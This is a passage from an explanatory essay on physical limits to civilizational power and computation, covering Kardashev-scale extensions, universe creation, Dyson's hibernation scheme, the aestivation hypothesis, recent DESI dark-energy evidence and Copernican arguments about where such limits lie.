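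The conservation of energy, the second law and the speed of light have survived much more serious challenges. Around 1930, energy seemed to disappear in some radioactive decays, and Niels Bohr was willing to give up the conservation of energy. Wolfgang Pauli instead proposed that an unseen particle carried the energy away, and experimenters detected this particle, the neutrino, in 1956. Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones, seemed to defeat the second law until physicists took account of the heat it must release when it clears its memory. In 2011 an experiment in Italy appeared to find neutrinos travelling faster than light, but a badly connected cable had produced the false result.

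The record therefore gives good reason to distrust limits based on cost or known methods, including the plateaus that Corbet and Gelis-Filho propose, but much less reason to expect a way around the second law. The comparison relies on hindsight, since Newton's mechanics also survived for two centuries before relativity replaced it. Sandberg and Manheim reply that new theories usually add to old ones instead of discarding them, as when Einstein explained gravity further without abolishing it. They also note that newer theories have tended to impose stricter limits. Relativity sets a maximum speed, which Newton's laws did not, and quantum mechanics restricts what anyone can know or manipulate at small scales.

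This reply is only partly convincing, because relativity also loosened a limit. Physicists learned from it that matter contains far more energy than burning it would release. They could again discover a larger supply of energy without finding a way around the second law. Sandberg and Manheim accept that some limits may be looser than they appear, but they argue that being wrong about a limit's value does not mean that no limit exists.

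Some limits are better supported than others. The existence of some limit on information storage is about as secure as the second law of thermodynamics. If a finite object could store infinite information, Maxwell's demon could record its measurements forever without erasing any, and so run a perpetual motion machine. Theorists have described states that would hold infinite information in a finite volume, but these appear to turn into black holes before anyone could use the information.

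The limit on the total over all time is less secure because it depends on dark energy, whose nature is unknown. Energy conservation does not guarantee this limit, because in general relativity an expanding universe has no fixed total energy. If dark energy keeps a constant density, its amount grows with the volume of space. Deutsch's hope of harnessing dark energy therefore does not conflict with conservation. But engines run on differences, such as a difference in temperature, and dark energy of constant density is the same everywhere.

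According to Sandberg and Manheim, the total could be infinite only if several independent parts of physics were wrong in specific ways. The expansion of the universe would have to stop accelerating permanently, and matter would have to last forever, although many theories predict that protons eventually decay. Even then, a civilization would hold only a finite amount of matter at any given time. Faster-than-light travel would also make more of the universe reachable, but under relativity it would allow messages to be sent into the past, which would lead to contradictions.

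### Control of a whole universe

Kardashev's scale stops at the galaxy. Galantai describes a Type IV civilization that would command the energy of a universe. In Ćirković's version, a Type 4 civilization would control everything within its cosmological horizon, fractional types above it would control several connected universes, and a Type 5 would manage the multiverse, a collection of many universes. He regards anything above Type 4 as beyond observation and dependent on extremely speculative theories.

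Type 4 is at least conceivable as an amount of power. It corresponds to 10⁴⁶ watts by Sagan's formula, and Ord's estimate for all the starlight in the affectable universe, 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, gives a K of 4.06. But the settlers who collected this light could not act as a single civilization, so Type 4 would describe the combined power of many separate ones. Galantai doubts that anyone could coordinate a task when an answer might take a billion years to arrive, and he warns against confusing settling space with possessing all its energy. Most of the galaxies that settlers could reach are also too far away for any message to come back.

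Type 5 fits the scale badly because another step of ten orders of magnitude leads to 10⁵⁶ watts, about ten thousand times the conjectured maximum for any one system. Universes that have no contact with each other could together exceed that maximum, but nobody could control them all.

A column in Big Think goes further by discussing whether a civilization could change the laws of physics. It includes astrophysicist Caleb Scharf's speculation that dark matter might be the work of beings who moved their world into a form that radiation and exploding stars could not harm. The column acknowledges that known physics may well set severe limits. If a civilization could alter a law, some deeper rule would still limit which alterations were possible.

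### Creating new universes

Galantai calls the creation of new universes the ultimate theoretical limit of cosmic engineering. He treats it separately from control of our own universe, since a civilization might be able to do either without the other. The best-known proposal is based on inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast for a tiny fraction of a second. A small region in the same high-energy state as the universe during that expansion, often called a bubble of false vacuum, might likewise expand and become a universe.

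In 1987 the physicists Edward Farhi and Alan Guth identified an obstacle to creating a universe in a laboratory. Under general relativity, a bubble large enough to become a universe would have to begin from a singularity, where density is infinite, and nobody knows how to make one. In 1990 Farhi, Guth and Jemal Guven examined whether people might be able to start with a smaller bubble, which would not need a singularity. It would normally collapse, but quantum mechanics might give it a small chance of jumping to the larger size. Calculating that chance reliably would require a theory of quantum gravity.

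The energy required may not be a serious obstacle. In some models the bubble would have a mass of only a few kilograms, although its makers would have to squeeze it into a space far smaller than a proton. Ćirković therefore suggests that a civilization might not need to rank high on Kardashev's scale to create a universe, and that doing so would not necessarily raise its rank.

The new universe would be of little use to its makers, even if it contained an enormous number of galaxies, because they could not control those galaxies. It would expand into space of its own, and from outside the bubble would look like a small black hole. Nobody could travel into it, send instructions to it or bring energy out of it. In Touchette and Lloyd's terms, the makers would be open-loop controllers, because they might choose some properties of the bubble at the start but could not correct anything that happened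 afterwards.

Inhabitants of the new universe could control matter there, so creating universes might still allow intelligent activity to continue without end. The makers could not confirm this. According to Galantai, the inhabitants could not tell whether anyone had made their universe either, so the existence of our own universe is no evidence that universes can be made. Vidal's *The Beginning and the End* (2013) calls a speculation scientific only if there are strong reasons to expect that observations will test it. It describes Giordano Bruno's belief in other solar systems as philosophical speculation that became scientific once telescopes could check it. By this standard, the creation of universes is still philosophical speculation.

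### Whether finite physics makes value finite

Sandberg and Manheim use the physical limits to argue that no decision can create infinite value. They assume that the speed of light is an absolute limit, that brains obey the laws of physics, and that a value matters to a decision only if it affects how someone compares possible outcomes. The reachable universe has finite volume and energy, and by their estimate it can hold at most 8.3 × 10¹²¹ bits, so it has a finite number of possible states. A ranking of all these states from worst to best would therefore have a finite number of steps.

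Many people would object that some things are infinitely better than others, for example that no number of bananas could make up for a human life. Sandberg and Manheim answer that finite numbers can represent even this preference. Suppose that any amount of good A is better than all possible amounts of B, that B is related to C in the same way, and that the universe has room for at most M units of each. Value can then be

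U = N_C + (M + 1) N_B + (M + 1)² N_A

where N_A, N_B and N_C are the amounts of each good. One unit of B is worth M + 1, which is more than M units of C. One unit of A is worth (M + 1)², which is one more than the greatest possible amounts of B and C together. The paper gives the weight of A as M² + 1, but this is too small. With M equal to 2, one unit of A would be worth 5, while two units of B and two of C would be worth 8. The larger weight corrects the mistake and leaves the conclusion intact.

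A commenter on *The Upper Limit of Value*, Manheim's LessWrong forum post announcing the paper, objects that people who do not know M cannot choose these weights. If they guess too low, they might trade a life for a million bananas. This makes the formula hard to use, but it does not make the value infinite, because the weights exist whether or not anyone knows them.

The limit on value is also much looser than the limit on control. Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states, so the number of steps in a ranking can grow exponentially with a civilization's resources, while the number of bits it can set grows only in proportion to them. A finite limit on value therefore gives little information about how much a civilization could do with matter.

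Other objections appeal to regions beyond our reach. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) notes that no cosmologist seems to have proposed an upper bound on the size of the whole universe. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin conclude in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* that the universe contains infinitely many civilizations exactly like ours. Bostrom explains in *Infinite Ethics* (2011) that this troubles some moral theories because adding a finite amount to a universe that already contains infinite good and infinite bad changes neither total. Sandberg and Manheim reply that decisions should depend on the difference they make, which is finite because nobody can affect the unreachable regions.

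Under some decision theories, however, people should choose as if they were choosing for all their exact copies. One argument in the LessWrong discussion is that, in an infinite universe, every choice would then have infinite consequences. Sandberg and Manheim consider it perverse to base ethics on such theories, since supporters usually defend the theories by pointing to better results in ordinary situations. Whichever side is right, the copies do not raise the upper limit on control, because each civilization would still control only the matter within its own reach.

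The same discussion raises the possibility that our universe is a simulation run in an outer world whose physics allows far more computation. Manheim answers that this would matter only if we could influence the outer world. Another commenter points out that the idea weakens the usual argument that we live in a simulation, because that argument uses our physics to infer what the outer world is like.

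A commenter on the EA Forum version of *The Upper Limit of Value* accepts that physics probably makes value finite, but puts the chance that physicists are wrong about this at more than 0.1%. Multiplying an infinite value by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected value, so even a small chance would outweigh every finite consideration. Manheim replies that physics would have to be wrong in very specific ways, and that it seems hard to justify neglecting a huge and nearly certain finite value for such a small chance.

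The paper also questions whether people should maximize expected value in this case. Someone who prefers a certain $100 to a 60% chance of $200 does worse on average if the offer comes up many times, which is a good reason to take the gamble each time. The question of which laws of physics are true comes up only once, so that reason does not apply. This answers the objection only for people willing to give up expected value in such cases. Neither position on how to act under uncertainty makes it more likely that physics allows infinite control.

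## Whether activity can go on forever in an accelerating universe

A civilization with a finite store of energy could perform only a finite number of operations if each used at least some fixed amount. But the Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so operations could use less energy as the universe cools. If each operation used half as much energy as the one before, an endless series would use only twice as much as the first. Gurses's finite total therefore holds only if something stops the energy per operation from falling forever. If nothing does, knowledge might grow without end, as Deutsch hopes.

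### Living more slowly in the cold

Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, worked out how life might survive forever in an expanding universe. He wrote two decades before astronomers discovered that the expansion is accelerating, so his model contained no dark energy. He also assumed that protons never decay and that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain, not on its material. If consciousness depended on the material, life would always need warmth and would eventually run out of fuel.

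His argument starts from a scaling hypothesis. If someone could copy a creature in a form adapted to a lower temperature, the copy would have the same experiences, but at a speed proportional to its temperature. A copy of a person at 3 kelvin would think at a hundredth of the speed of the original at 300 kelvin. The hypothesis is plausible because the equations of quantum mechanics link energy and time, but nobody can test it yet.

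Dyson measures a creature's complexity, Q, by the disorder it produces in one moment of experience. A person gives off about 200 watts at 300 kelvin and has roughly one such moment per second, which makes Q about 10²³ bits. For ten billion people, Q is 10³³ bits. The power that a society uses is proportional to

Q × T²

where T is its temperature. One factor of T is there because getting rid of a bit takes less energy in the cold, and the other because the society produces fewer bits per second. Halving the temperature therefore halves the speed of life but cuts its power to a quarter, so each moment of experience uses half as much energy.

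Slowing down is not enough, because the society must also shed its heat. Dyson proved that the maximum power a fixed number of electrons can radiate falls as T³, while the heat the society produces falls only as T². Below a certain temperature, the society would produce more heat than it could radiate. For a society with humanity's complexity and as many electrons as the Earth's biosphere, that temperature is about 10⁻²¹ kelvin. The society would then need only about 5 × 10⁻³⁵ watts, but using any constant power would eventually exhaust a finite store of energy.

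The solution he found was hibernation. The society would be active for only part of the time and would go on radiating heat while it slept. Suppose that its temperature and the fraction of time it is awake both fall as t⁻ᵃ, where t is the age of the universe. The pace of experience is proportional to the temperature and the waking fraction, and the power to the waking fraction and the square of the temperature:

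pace of experience ∝ t⁻ᵃ × t⁻ᵃ = t⁻²ᵃ

power ∝ t⁻ᵃ × (t⁻ᵃ)² = t⁻³ᵃ

A quantity that falls as t⁻ⁿ adds up to an infinite total if n is 1 or less, and to a finite total if n is more than 1. The total experience is therefore infinite if a is at most ½, and the total energy is finite if a is more than ⅓. Any value between ⅓ and ½ gives endless experience on a finite store. Dyson chose ⅜ as an example. With t measured in units of the universe's present age, the totals from now until a later time t are

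experience ∝ ∫ t^(−3/4) dt = 4(t^(1/4) − 1)

energy ∝ ∫ t^(−9/8) dt = 8(1 − t^(−1/8))

The first grows without limit, while the second never exceeds 8. All future life would thus use only as much energy as the society would need to live at its present rate for eight times the present age of the universe. For ten billion people at 200 watts each, this is about 6 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun radiates in four or five hours. (Dyson wrote eight hours, but his own figure for the energy gives the shorter time.)

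When the universe was a hundred million times its present age, this society would live at 0.3 kelvin, be awake a thousandth of the time and use a billionth of its original power. To double its total experience, it would have to wait until the universe was about sixteen times older.

The plan fails in a universe that collapses evenly, because the rising temperature would make even a finite amount of experience require infinite energy. Tipler's scenario avoids this only by assuming an uneven collapse.

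### Alarm clocks, frozen matter and analogue life

Krauss and Starkman (2000) argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that the hibernation plan fails in any expanding universe. A hibernating society needs an alarm clock. A clock that runs continuously has a minimum temperature and power, so it eventually uses up the society's energy. Any clock made from a finite amount of matter will also break at some point, and if everyone is asleep, nobody will repair it.

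They also doubt that the society could keep cooling. At very low temperatures, heat radiation has a wavelength much longer than the radiator, which therefore emits it poorly. Matter can also give up energy only in discrete steps. Once the thermal energy is far below the smallest step, the matter is effectively frozen and cannot process information.

In *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, Dyson (2001) accepted this last argument for digital life, which stores information in separate states such as 0 and 1. He argued that it need not apply to analogue life, which uses continuously varying quantities. His example, from a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, was an intelligent cloud of electrically charged dust. The cloud would store information in the positions and movements of its grains, and would expand as it cooled.

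Dyson calculated that the number of quantum states available to each grain increases as the 3/2 power of the cloud's size, L. The volume in which a grain can move grows as L³. The grain's kinetic energy falls as 1/L, so its momentum falls as L^(−1/2), and the range of possible momenta in three dimensions falls as L^(−3/2). The number of states is proportional to the product of the volume and this range, which grows as L^(3/2). A cloud that became a hundred times larger would have a thousand times as many states per grain, enough for about ten more bits each. Its memory could therefore grow forever without new matter, although more and more slowly.

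This answers the claim that every finite system must freeze, provided the system can keep expanding. It does not solve the alarm clock problem, since a clock in a cloud could also fail. It also does not explain how a cloud would compute reliably while the forces between its grains kept weakening.

### The lowest temperature in an accelerating universe

A constant dark energy causes a more basic problem. It surrounds every observer with an event horizon, and quantum theory predicts that this horizon gives off faint radiation, as the horizon of a black hole does. The radiation has the temperature

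T = ħH / 2πk

where H is the relative rate at which space expands once dark energy dominates. The formula used by Ćirković and Radujkov, in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, gives about 2.3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin for current measurements of the expansion. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, give 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. The cosmic microwave background will have cooled to this level in a little over a trillion years, though starlight and other sources will keep space warmer for much longer. After that, there will be no further cooling.

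A society could cool itself below the temperature of the horizon's radiation only by using energy to pump heat out. It could not use the radiation as fuel, because cooling a body enough to absorb the radiation takes more energy than it supplies.

Because of the minimum temperature, hibernation cannot provide endless experience from a finite store of energy. The energy needed for one moment of experience is proportional to the temperature, so it can no longer shrink towards zero. For a society of humanity's complexity, each moment takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Dyson's store of 6 × 10³⁰ joules would therefore last for at most about 2 × 10⁵⁰ moments of roughly a second each, a total of more than 10⁴² years of experience. Hibernating longer would not increase this total.

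The expanding cloud would also fail, because dark energy pulls apart anything that gravity or another force does not hold together. Gravity could hold together a cloud with the mass of the Sun only up to a radius of a few hundred light-years. Other forces might bind a larger cloud, but it would still have to fit within the event horizon, so the number of its states could not grow forever.

### Whether reversible computing escapes

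A civilization with a finite memory could not do new things forever, even if it used reversible computing, in which a step has no minimum energy because it loses no information.

In a reversible computer, each state of the memory leads to exactly one other state and can be reached from exactly one, so a computer left to itself must eventually return to where it started. Three bits have eight possible states, so a three-bit computer returns within eight steps. A computer with a large memory could take extremely long to return, but it would then repeat the same calculation. To do anything new, it would have to erase something, which releases heat. Krauss and Starkman do not consider the endless "reshuffling of the same data" to be life.

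Even endless repetition would require a machine that never made mistakes. Sandberg and colleagues note that heat can flip a stored bit and that quantum tunnelling can do so even in the cold. Larger, heavier bits make both kinds of error extremely rare but not impossible. The computer must eventually erase each error.

Running more slowly reduces the loss from friction but leaves more time for errors. Suppose that a step lasting a time τ produces F/τ of disorder through friction and Rτ through errors. The total reaches its minimum, 2√(FR), when τ = √(F/R). As long as errors occur at a constant rate, however small, every step produces at least this much disorder. If dark energy is constant, removing that disorder takes a minimum amount of energy, so a finite store of energy still runs out.

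### Waiting for a colder universe

A civilization can erase only a finite number of bits, but it might increase that number by waiting. Sandberg and colleagues propose that advanced civilizations would gather resources early and then aestivate, or lie dormant until the universe cools. At today's background temperature, the energy in one solar mass is enough to erase at most about 7 × 10⁶⁹ bits. At the universe's final temperature, it would be enough to erase about 10³⁰ times as many. They suggest that this might explain why we see no other civilizations.

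The gain would be much smaller in practice, because a civilization's waste heat keeps it warmer than its surroundings. One that filled a supercluster of galaxies with a radius of 160 million light-years would have a temperature of 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ kelvin even if it used only one watt. To get colder, it would have to use its energy more slowly still. Sandberg and colleagues consider three ways in which it might use up the supercluster's ordinary matter:

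| Temperature | Power | How long the energy lasts | Bits erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 5.7 × 10²¹ W | 10³³ years | 10⁹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁸ K | 10¹⁰ W | 6 × 10⁴⁴ years | 10⁹³ |
| About 10⁻³⁰ K | About 10⁻⁷⁵ W | About 10¹³⁰ years | 10¹¹⁵ |

The paper gives 10⁸⁰ bits for the first case, but the energy and temperature it uses imply about 10⁹⁰. Only the first of the three cases finishes within 10³³ years, which the paper uses there as a deadline set by proton decay. Waiting in the first case would allow about 360,000 times as many erasures as at today's background temperature. The full factor of 10³⁰ would require matter to last vastly longer and would leave a pause of about 10¹⁷ years after each erased bit.

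Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that the proposal treats the sky as the only place to put disorder. They argue that a civilization uses up order when it erases bits, and that it can move disorder from its memory into any system that is not yet fully disordered, whatever the temperature of the sky.

Take two blocks that each absorb 1,000 joules per kelvin, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 100. Heat flowing between them can drive a machine that erases bits and puts the disorder into the colder block. The blocks end up at 250 kelvin, and their total entropy has risen by

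1,000 × ln(250² / (400 × 100)) = 446 joules per kelvin

That is enough to erase 4.7 × 10²⁵ bits. This number does not depend on the temperature of the sky, so waiting for the sky to cool would not increase it. The universe today is full of temperature differences, such as those between hot stars and cold planets, and a civilization could use them now without losing anything later.

Waiting would help only after a civilization had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every difference within it. The matter would then all be at one temperature, and the only contrast left would be with the cooling sky. Exploiting that contrast in small steps would gain the civilization almost nothing, because halving the size of each temperature step doubles the number of steps but quarters the gain from each, which halves the total. It would gain much more by waiting until the sky had finished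 cooling.

Even then, Bennett and colleagues suggest, a civilization could enclose some of the background radiation in a large container and use it as a controlled cold reservoir, as long as it had matter left to build more containers. The cooling sky is therefore another reason to acquire matter early, even matter with no useful energy. They caution that their model leaves out the thinning of the radiation and the limits of insulation, so the benefit of waiting might disappear in a realistic universe. Their objection is convincing for the present era, when most order is lost as stars shine into empty space. It affects when a civilization should act, but it doesn't make the total amount of activity infinite.

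### Is dark energy weakening?

The minimum temperature is permanent only if dark energy stays constant, and measurements since 2024 have cast doubt on that. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps the distances between galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, now about 500 million light-years. Cosmologists measure how large this distance appears in different eras to work out how fast space was expanding.

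They describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. A constant dark energy has w = −1. If w is greater than −1, the density falls as space expands. To test for change, cosmologists usually fit the formula

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

where a is the size of space compared with today, w₀ is the present value of w, and wₐ describes how it changes. A constant dark energy has w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0. The fits to the DESI data prefer a w that was below −1 in the past and is above it now, which would mean that dark energy is weakening.

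The 2025 results used about 14 million galaxies and quasars. Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, a Czech news report, puts the preference for changing dark energy at 3.1 sigma when cosmologists combined DESI with the microwave background, and at 2.8 to 4.2 sigma when they added supernovae (exploding stars). Sigma measures how surprising a result would be if dark energy were constant. Chance alone would produce a result of at least 3 sigma about once in 370 times, and at least 4.2 sigma about once in 37,000. Physicists normally require 5 sigma to claim a discovery.

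Newer analyses have weakened the result somewhat. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026) reports that revised supernova data lower the combined preference to 3.2–3.4 sigma, but still calls the evidence convincing. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) adds new measurements of hydrogen gas in the distant universe and finds a preference of 2.7 sigma in combination with microwave background data, down from about 3 sigma.

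| Data | Preference for changing dark energy |
|---|---|
| DESI 2025 and microwave background | 3.1 sigma |
| The same with supernovae | 2.8 to 4.2 sigma |
| With revised supernova data | 3.2 to 3.4 sigma |
| DESI with new hydrogen measurements and microwave background | 2.7 sigma |

These four results share much of the same data, so they are not independent confirmations. Much of the dispute concerns the supernovae. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) warns that the strength of the result depends heavily on which supernova catalogue cosmologists use and how they calibrate it. According to *Иллюзия новой физики*, a Russian news report from mosregtoday.ru, Samsuzzaman Afroz and Suvodip Mukherjee found that the distances in one catalogue did not fit with DESI's. When they allowed for the mismatch, the sign of change became much weaker and the data were again consistent with a constant.

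Some preference for dark energy that changes over time remains when supernovae are left out, so errors in supernova calibration cannot explain all of it. The remaining preference comes from comparing DESI with the microwave background. *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) puts the disagreement between these two datasets at 2 to 3.7 sigma if dark energy is constant. The disagreement is smaller if dark energy changes, but an unnoticed error in either dataset might also explain it.

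*An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal* (2026) points out that testing the same hypothesis with each data release creates more chances for a false alarm, which changes what a given sigma means. It also cites a comparison that penalizes the model of changing dark energy for its extra parameters. The comparison favours constant dark energy by odds of only about 1.8 to 1, which barely distinguishes the two models.

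Some cosmologists nevertheless find the evidence persuasive. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. The evidence is strong enough to make constant dark energy an assumption rather than an established fact, but too weak to justify replacing that assumption. DESI's analysis of its full five-year survey of 47 million galaxies and quasars should appear in 2027.

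### What a weaker dark energy would change

Even a clear discovery that dark energy had weakened would leave the distant future uncertain. The usual formula describes the past and cannot be extended indefinitely into the future, because if wₐ is negative, w grows without limit as space expands. Dark energy might fade to nothing, settle at a lower value or become negative, and each outcome would affect the total differently.

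| Future of dark energy | Lowest temperature | Region within reach | Endless experience on finite energy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | About 10⁻³⁰ K | Finite | No |
| Settles at a lower value | Lower, but above zero | Larger, but finite | No |
| Fades slowly, and expansion keeps accelerating | None | Finite | The sums allow it |
| Fades fast enough to end the acceleration | None | Grows without limit | The sums allow it |
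| Becomes negative and causes a collapse | Temperature rises | Finite | Not in an even collapse |

If dark energy settled at a lower density, the gain would be modest. The minimum temperature is proportional to the square root of that density, so reducing the density to a hundredth would lower the temperature to a tenth and allow ten times as much experience from the same energy.

If dark energy faded towards zero, the minimum temperature would disappear even if the expansion continued to accelerate. If the dark energy density falls as a⁻ⁿ, with n between 0 and 2, the expansion rate H and the horizon temperature both fall as 1/t. The temperature in the hibernation plan falls more slowly, as t^(−3/8), so it would stay above the horizon temperature, and the plan's calculations would hold again.

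If n were 2 or more, the acceleration would stop, and ever more of the universe would come within reach. Krauss and Starkman argue that a civilization still could not gather infinite energy, because matter and radiation thin out faster than any machine could extend its reach. A machine that attracted matter by gravity would eventually be unable to overcome the expansion. Even a black hole that swallowed radiation would collect only a finite amount unless it started with about ten thousand times the mass of the visible universe.

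This would not rule out the hibernation plan, which needs only a finite store, but broken clocks, limited memory and the possible decay of matter would remain problems. If protons last for 10³⁴ years, a society following the schedule with a equal to ⅜ would experience roughly 50 quadrillion years before the matter it was made of began to disappear.

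## The Copernican objection to an upper limit near us

Whatever dark energy turns out to be, known physics would let a civilization do vastly more with matter than humanity does now. Anyone who expects a limit close to present technology must therefore explain what else would stop every civilization. The Copernican objection adds another difficulty: a limit that close would put humanity in a special place. The objection has four premises:

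1. One upper limit applies to every intelligence, wherever and whenever it lives.
2. Before we look at any evidence, the limit could lie anywhere in an enormous range of capabilities.
3. If it lies close to present technology, humans have almost reached the top after only a few centuries of science and industry.
4. We should not assume that our position is special unless we have evidence for it.

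If the premises are correct, people who believe in a near limit bear the burden of proof, although they could still be right. The objection does not count against a distant limit, or against the view that no limit exists, because neither would place humanity near the top.

This is a reconstruction, since the objection does not seem to have a standard published form. The nearest argument in print is in *Fermi's Paradox* (Ćirković 2009), which describes a tension between the Copernican principle and the belief in unlimited progress. If Earth is typical, older civilizations show roughly what its future will be. If progress is also unlimited, some of them should have become powerful enough for astronomers to notice, but astronomers have noticed none. Together, the two beliefs lead to "either contradiction or bleak prospects for our future". This is almost the reverse of the Copernican objection,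 because it implies that humanity is less likely to advance far.

*Implications of the Copernican Principle for Our Future Prospects* (Gott, 1993) explains that the principle works in astronomy because there are few special places and many ordinary ones, so an observer is probably in an ordinary one. That reasoning needs a large number of cases. Astronomers can compare the Earth with other planets and the Milky Way with other galaxies, but there is only one upper limit, and it was not chosen at random. The Copernican objection therefore cannot rely on a count of cases, and is instead advice about what to believe before the evidence comes in.

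### What the ages of planets add

Humanity is probably young compared with other civilizations, if there are any. Ćirković cites calculations by Lineweaver and colleagues that Earth-like planets began to form more than 9 billion years ago and have a median age of 6.4 billion years, give or take 0.7 billion. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. If civilizations elsewhere took as long to appear as ours did, the typical one would have appeared about 1.9 billion years before ours. By the estimates Ćirković uses, settling the whole Galaxy would take between one million and 100 million years.

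The head start of 1.9 billion years makes a near limit look stranger. Humans have had industrial technology for about 250 years, or one part in 7.6 million of that time. If the limit is near, those 250 years brought us most of the way to it, and the next 1.9 billion years would add almost nothing. A distant limit would mean that humans are far behind older civilizations, as we would expect of beginners.

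A near limit remains possible, because many things grow quickly and then stop. Bacteria, for example, can fill a dish in a day or two and then run out of food. Human technology is young wherever the limit lies, so its youth does not favour either view. The ages of planets are a reason to expect other civilizations to be ahead of us, but the limit determines how far ahead they can be.

The step from old planets to old civilizations is also uncertain. Ćirković later wrote that "naive Copernicanism" would suggest it. Intelligence might usually take much longer to evolve than it did here, or civilizations might not survive. Violent explosions called gamma-ray bursts might also have repeatedly wiped out complex life across much of the Galaxy, and only recently become rare enough for civilizations to appear. Many planets would then be older than the Earth without having older civilizations. Ćirković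 favours explanations of this kind because they keep the Copernican principle and give up only the assumption that conditions in the Galaxy change gradually.

### The chance of a limit within a factor of ten

On Gurses's scale, about 76 orders of magnitude separate the number of operations humanity could perform with all its power from the number the highest technology could perform. If the limit is equally likely to fall in each of those orders, the chance that it lies within a factor of ten of us is 1 in 76, or 1.3%.

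The chance rises to 8% if the limit can be anywhere within a factor of a million of our present level. Corbet's plateau could allow about twenty million times humanity's present power. At our energy per operation, that is 7.3 orders of magnitude above us, and the chance of a limit at or below that level is about 10%. The objection is therefore much stronger against a limit just above present technology than against a plateau that leaves room for centuries of growth.

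All these figures depend on a prior, the belief someone holds before seeing the evidence. In *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, Lacki (2016) treats the principle of mediocrity as a rule for choosing priors that, without evidence, give equal weight to every value. But a prior that gives equal weight to every value of a quantity doesn't do the same for its logarithm, so people who agree to be neutral can still disagree completely about the odds.

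Lacki developed a prior for the chance that intelligence evolves on a suitable planet. If intelligence needs N independent conditions, each with a chance of one half, the overall chance is 2⁻ᴺ. Nobody knows even roughly how large N is, so he spreads belief evenly over the logarithm of a logarithm. The same approach could suit someone who had no idea how many orders of magnitude of progress remain. Let M be the limit divided by humanity's present capacity, with a maximum of 10⁷⁶. If belief is even over ln(1 + ln M), the chance that M is 10 or less is

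ln(1 + ln 10) / ln(1 + ln 10⁷⁶) = 1.19 / 5.17 = 23%

| Prior for the limit | Chance of a limit within a factor of ten |
|---|---|
| Even over operations per second | About 1 in 10⁷⁵ |
| Even over orders of magnitude | 1 in 76 |
| Even over the logarithm of a logarithm, adapted from Lacki | About 1 in 4 |
| 20% for an unknown barrier within a factor of ten, the rest even over orders of magnitude | About 1 in 5 |

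The last row describes someone who thinks Gelis-Filho might be right that every civilization meets an obstacle soon after reaching our level. This person already allows for a special reason why the limit would be near, so the Copernican objection has little effect.

The chance also depends on the top of the range, which for Gurses rests on a conjecture about maximum power. If the top were 20 orders of magnitude above us, the chance would be 1 in 20. If the range had no top, the chance would be zero, and no evidence could raise it. Lacki finds the same fault in an argument by the physicist Max Tegmark that we are probably alone in the observable universe. Tegmark treats each order of magnitude as equally likely for the chance that intelligence evolves on a planet, but doesn't say how small that chance could be. If it could be as small as physics seems to allow, someone with this prior would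 dismiss even excellent evidence of aliens as a hallucination or a fraud.

Evidence about real machines is more useful than any of these priors. A logic gate uses roughly 17,000 times as much energy to switch as a ribosome uses to specify a bit. The limit on operations could lie within a factor of ten of what we can do now only if something prevented every civilization from building machines nearly as efficient as the ones in living cells, and no known law does that.

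### Mediocrity as an argument for a plateau

Corbet uses the same principle to reach the opposite conclusion. He adopts the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner's 1961 assumption that anything apparently peculiar to us is "one out of many and is probably average". Humanity would be extraordinary if it were the only civilization in the Galaxy, so Corbet infers that there are others. Since astronomers have found no sign of huge engineering projects, he infers that the others have levelled off and that we will too.

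The principle of mediocrity supports only the inference that other civilizations exist. The inference that technology plateaus rests on the absence of detected signs of them, and on Corbet's separate reasons for thinking that technology is slowing down. Someone could accept that humans are average and explain that absence differently, for example by supposing that civilizations soon die out.

Corbet's view makes our level of technology fairly ordinary, but it also makes our moment in history very rare. Almost every civilization in his Galaxy is already on the plateau, and humans are not. If a civilization lasts a million years and takes a thousand years to reach the plateau, 99.9% of civilizations are there at any moment, and we belong to the other 0.1%.

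The Sun raises a similar problem. Small, dim stars called M dwarfs are about ten times as common as stars like the Sun, so we might expect a typical civilization to orbit one. Corbet concludes that M dwarfs must be unsuitable for technological civilizations, since the Galaxy would otherwise be full of them. He may be right, because M dwarfs produce intense flares, and a planet warm enough for liquid water would probably keep one side permanently facing the star. But he excludes M dwarfs first and only then assumes that the Sun is typical of the remaining stars.

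### Gott's interval

Gott applied the Copernican principle to time. If we see something at a random moment of its existence, there is a 95% chance that the moment falls within the middle 95% of its lifetime, with between 2.5% and 97.5% of that lifetime already past. If 97.5% is past, the remaining time is 2.5/97.5, or 1/39, of the time so far. If only 2.5% is past, the remaining time is 39 times as long. The 95% interval for the future is therefore

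past / 39 < future < 39 × past

The corresponding 50% interval for how much longer something will last runs from a third of its current age to three times that age. Gott's favourite example is the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he visited it in 1969. The 50% interval for its remaining life was 2⅔ to 24 years, and it fell 20 years after his visit.

Industrial growth has lasted about 250 years. Gott's formula gives it a 95% chance of lasting between 6 and 9,750 more years. At 2% a year, humanity's capacity would grow by about 13% in 6 years. If nothing else stopped it, it would grow by 84 orders of magnitude in 9,750 years, which is more than the distance to the top of Gurses's scale. The interval therefore gives almost no information about where the upper limit lies.

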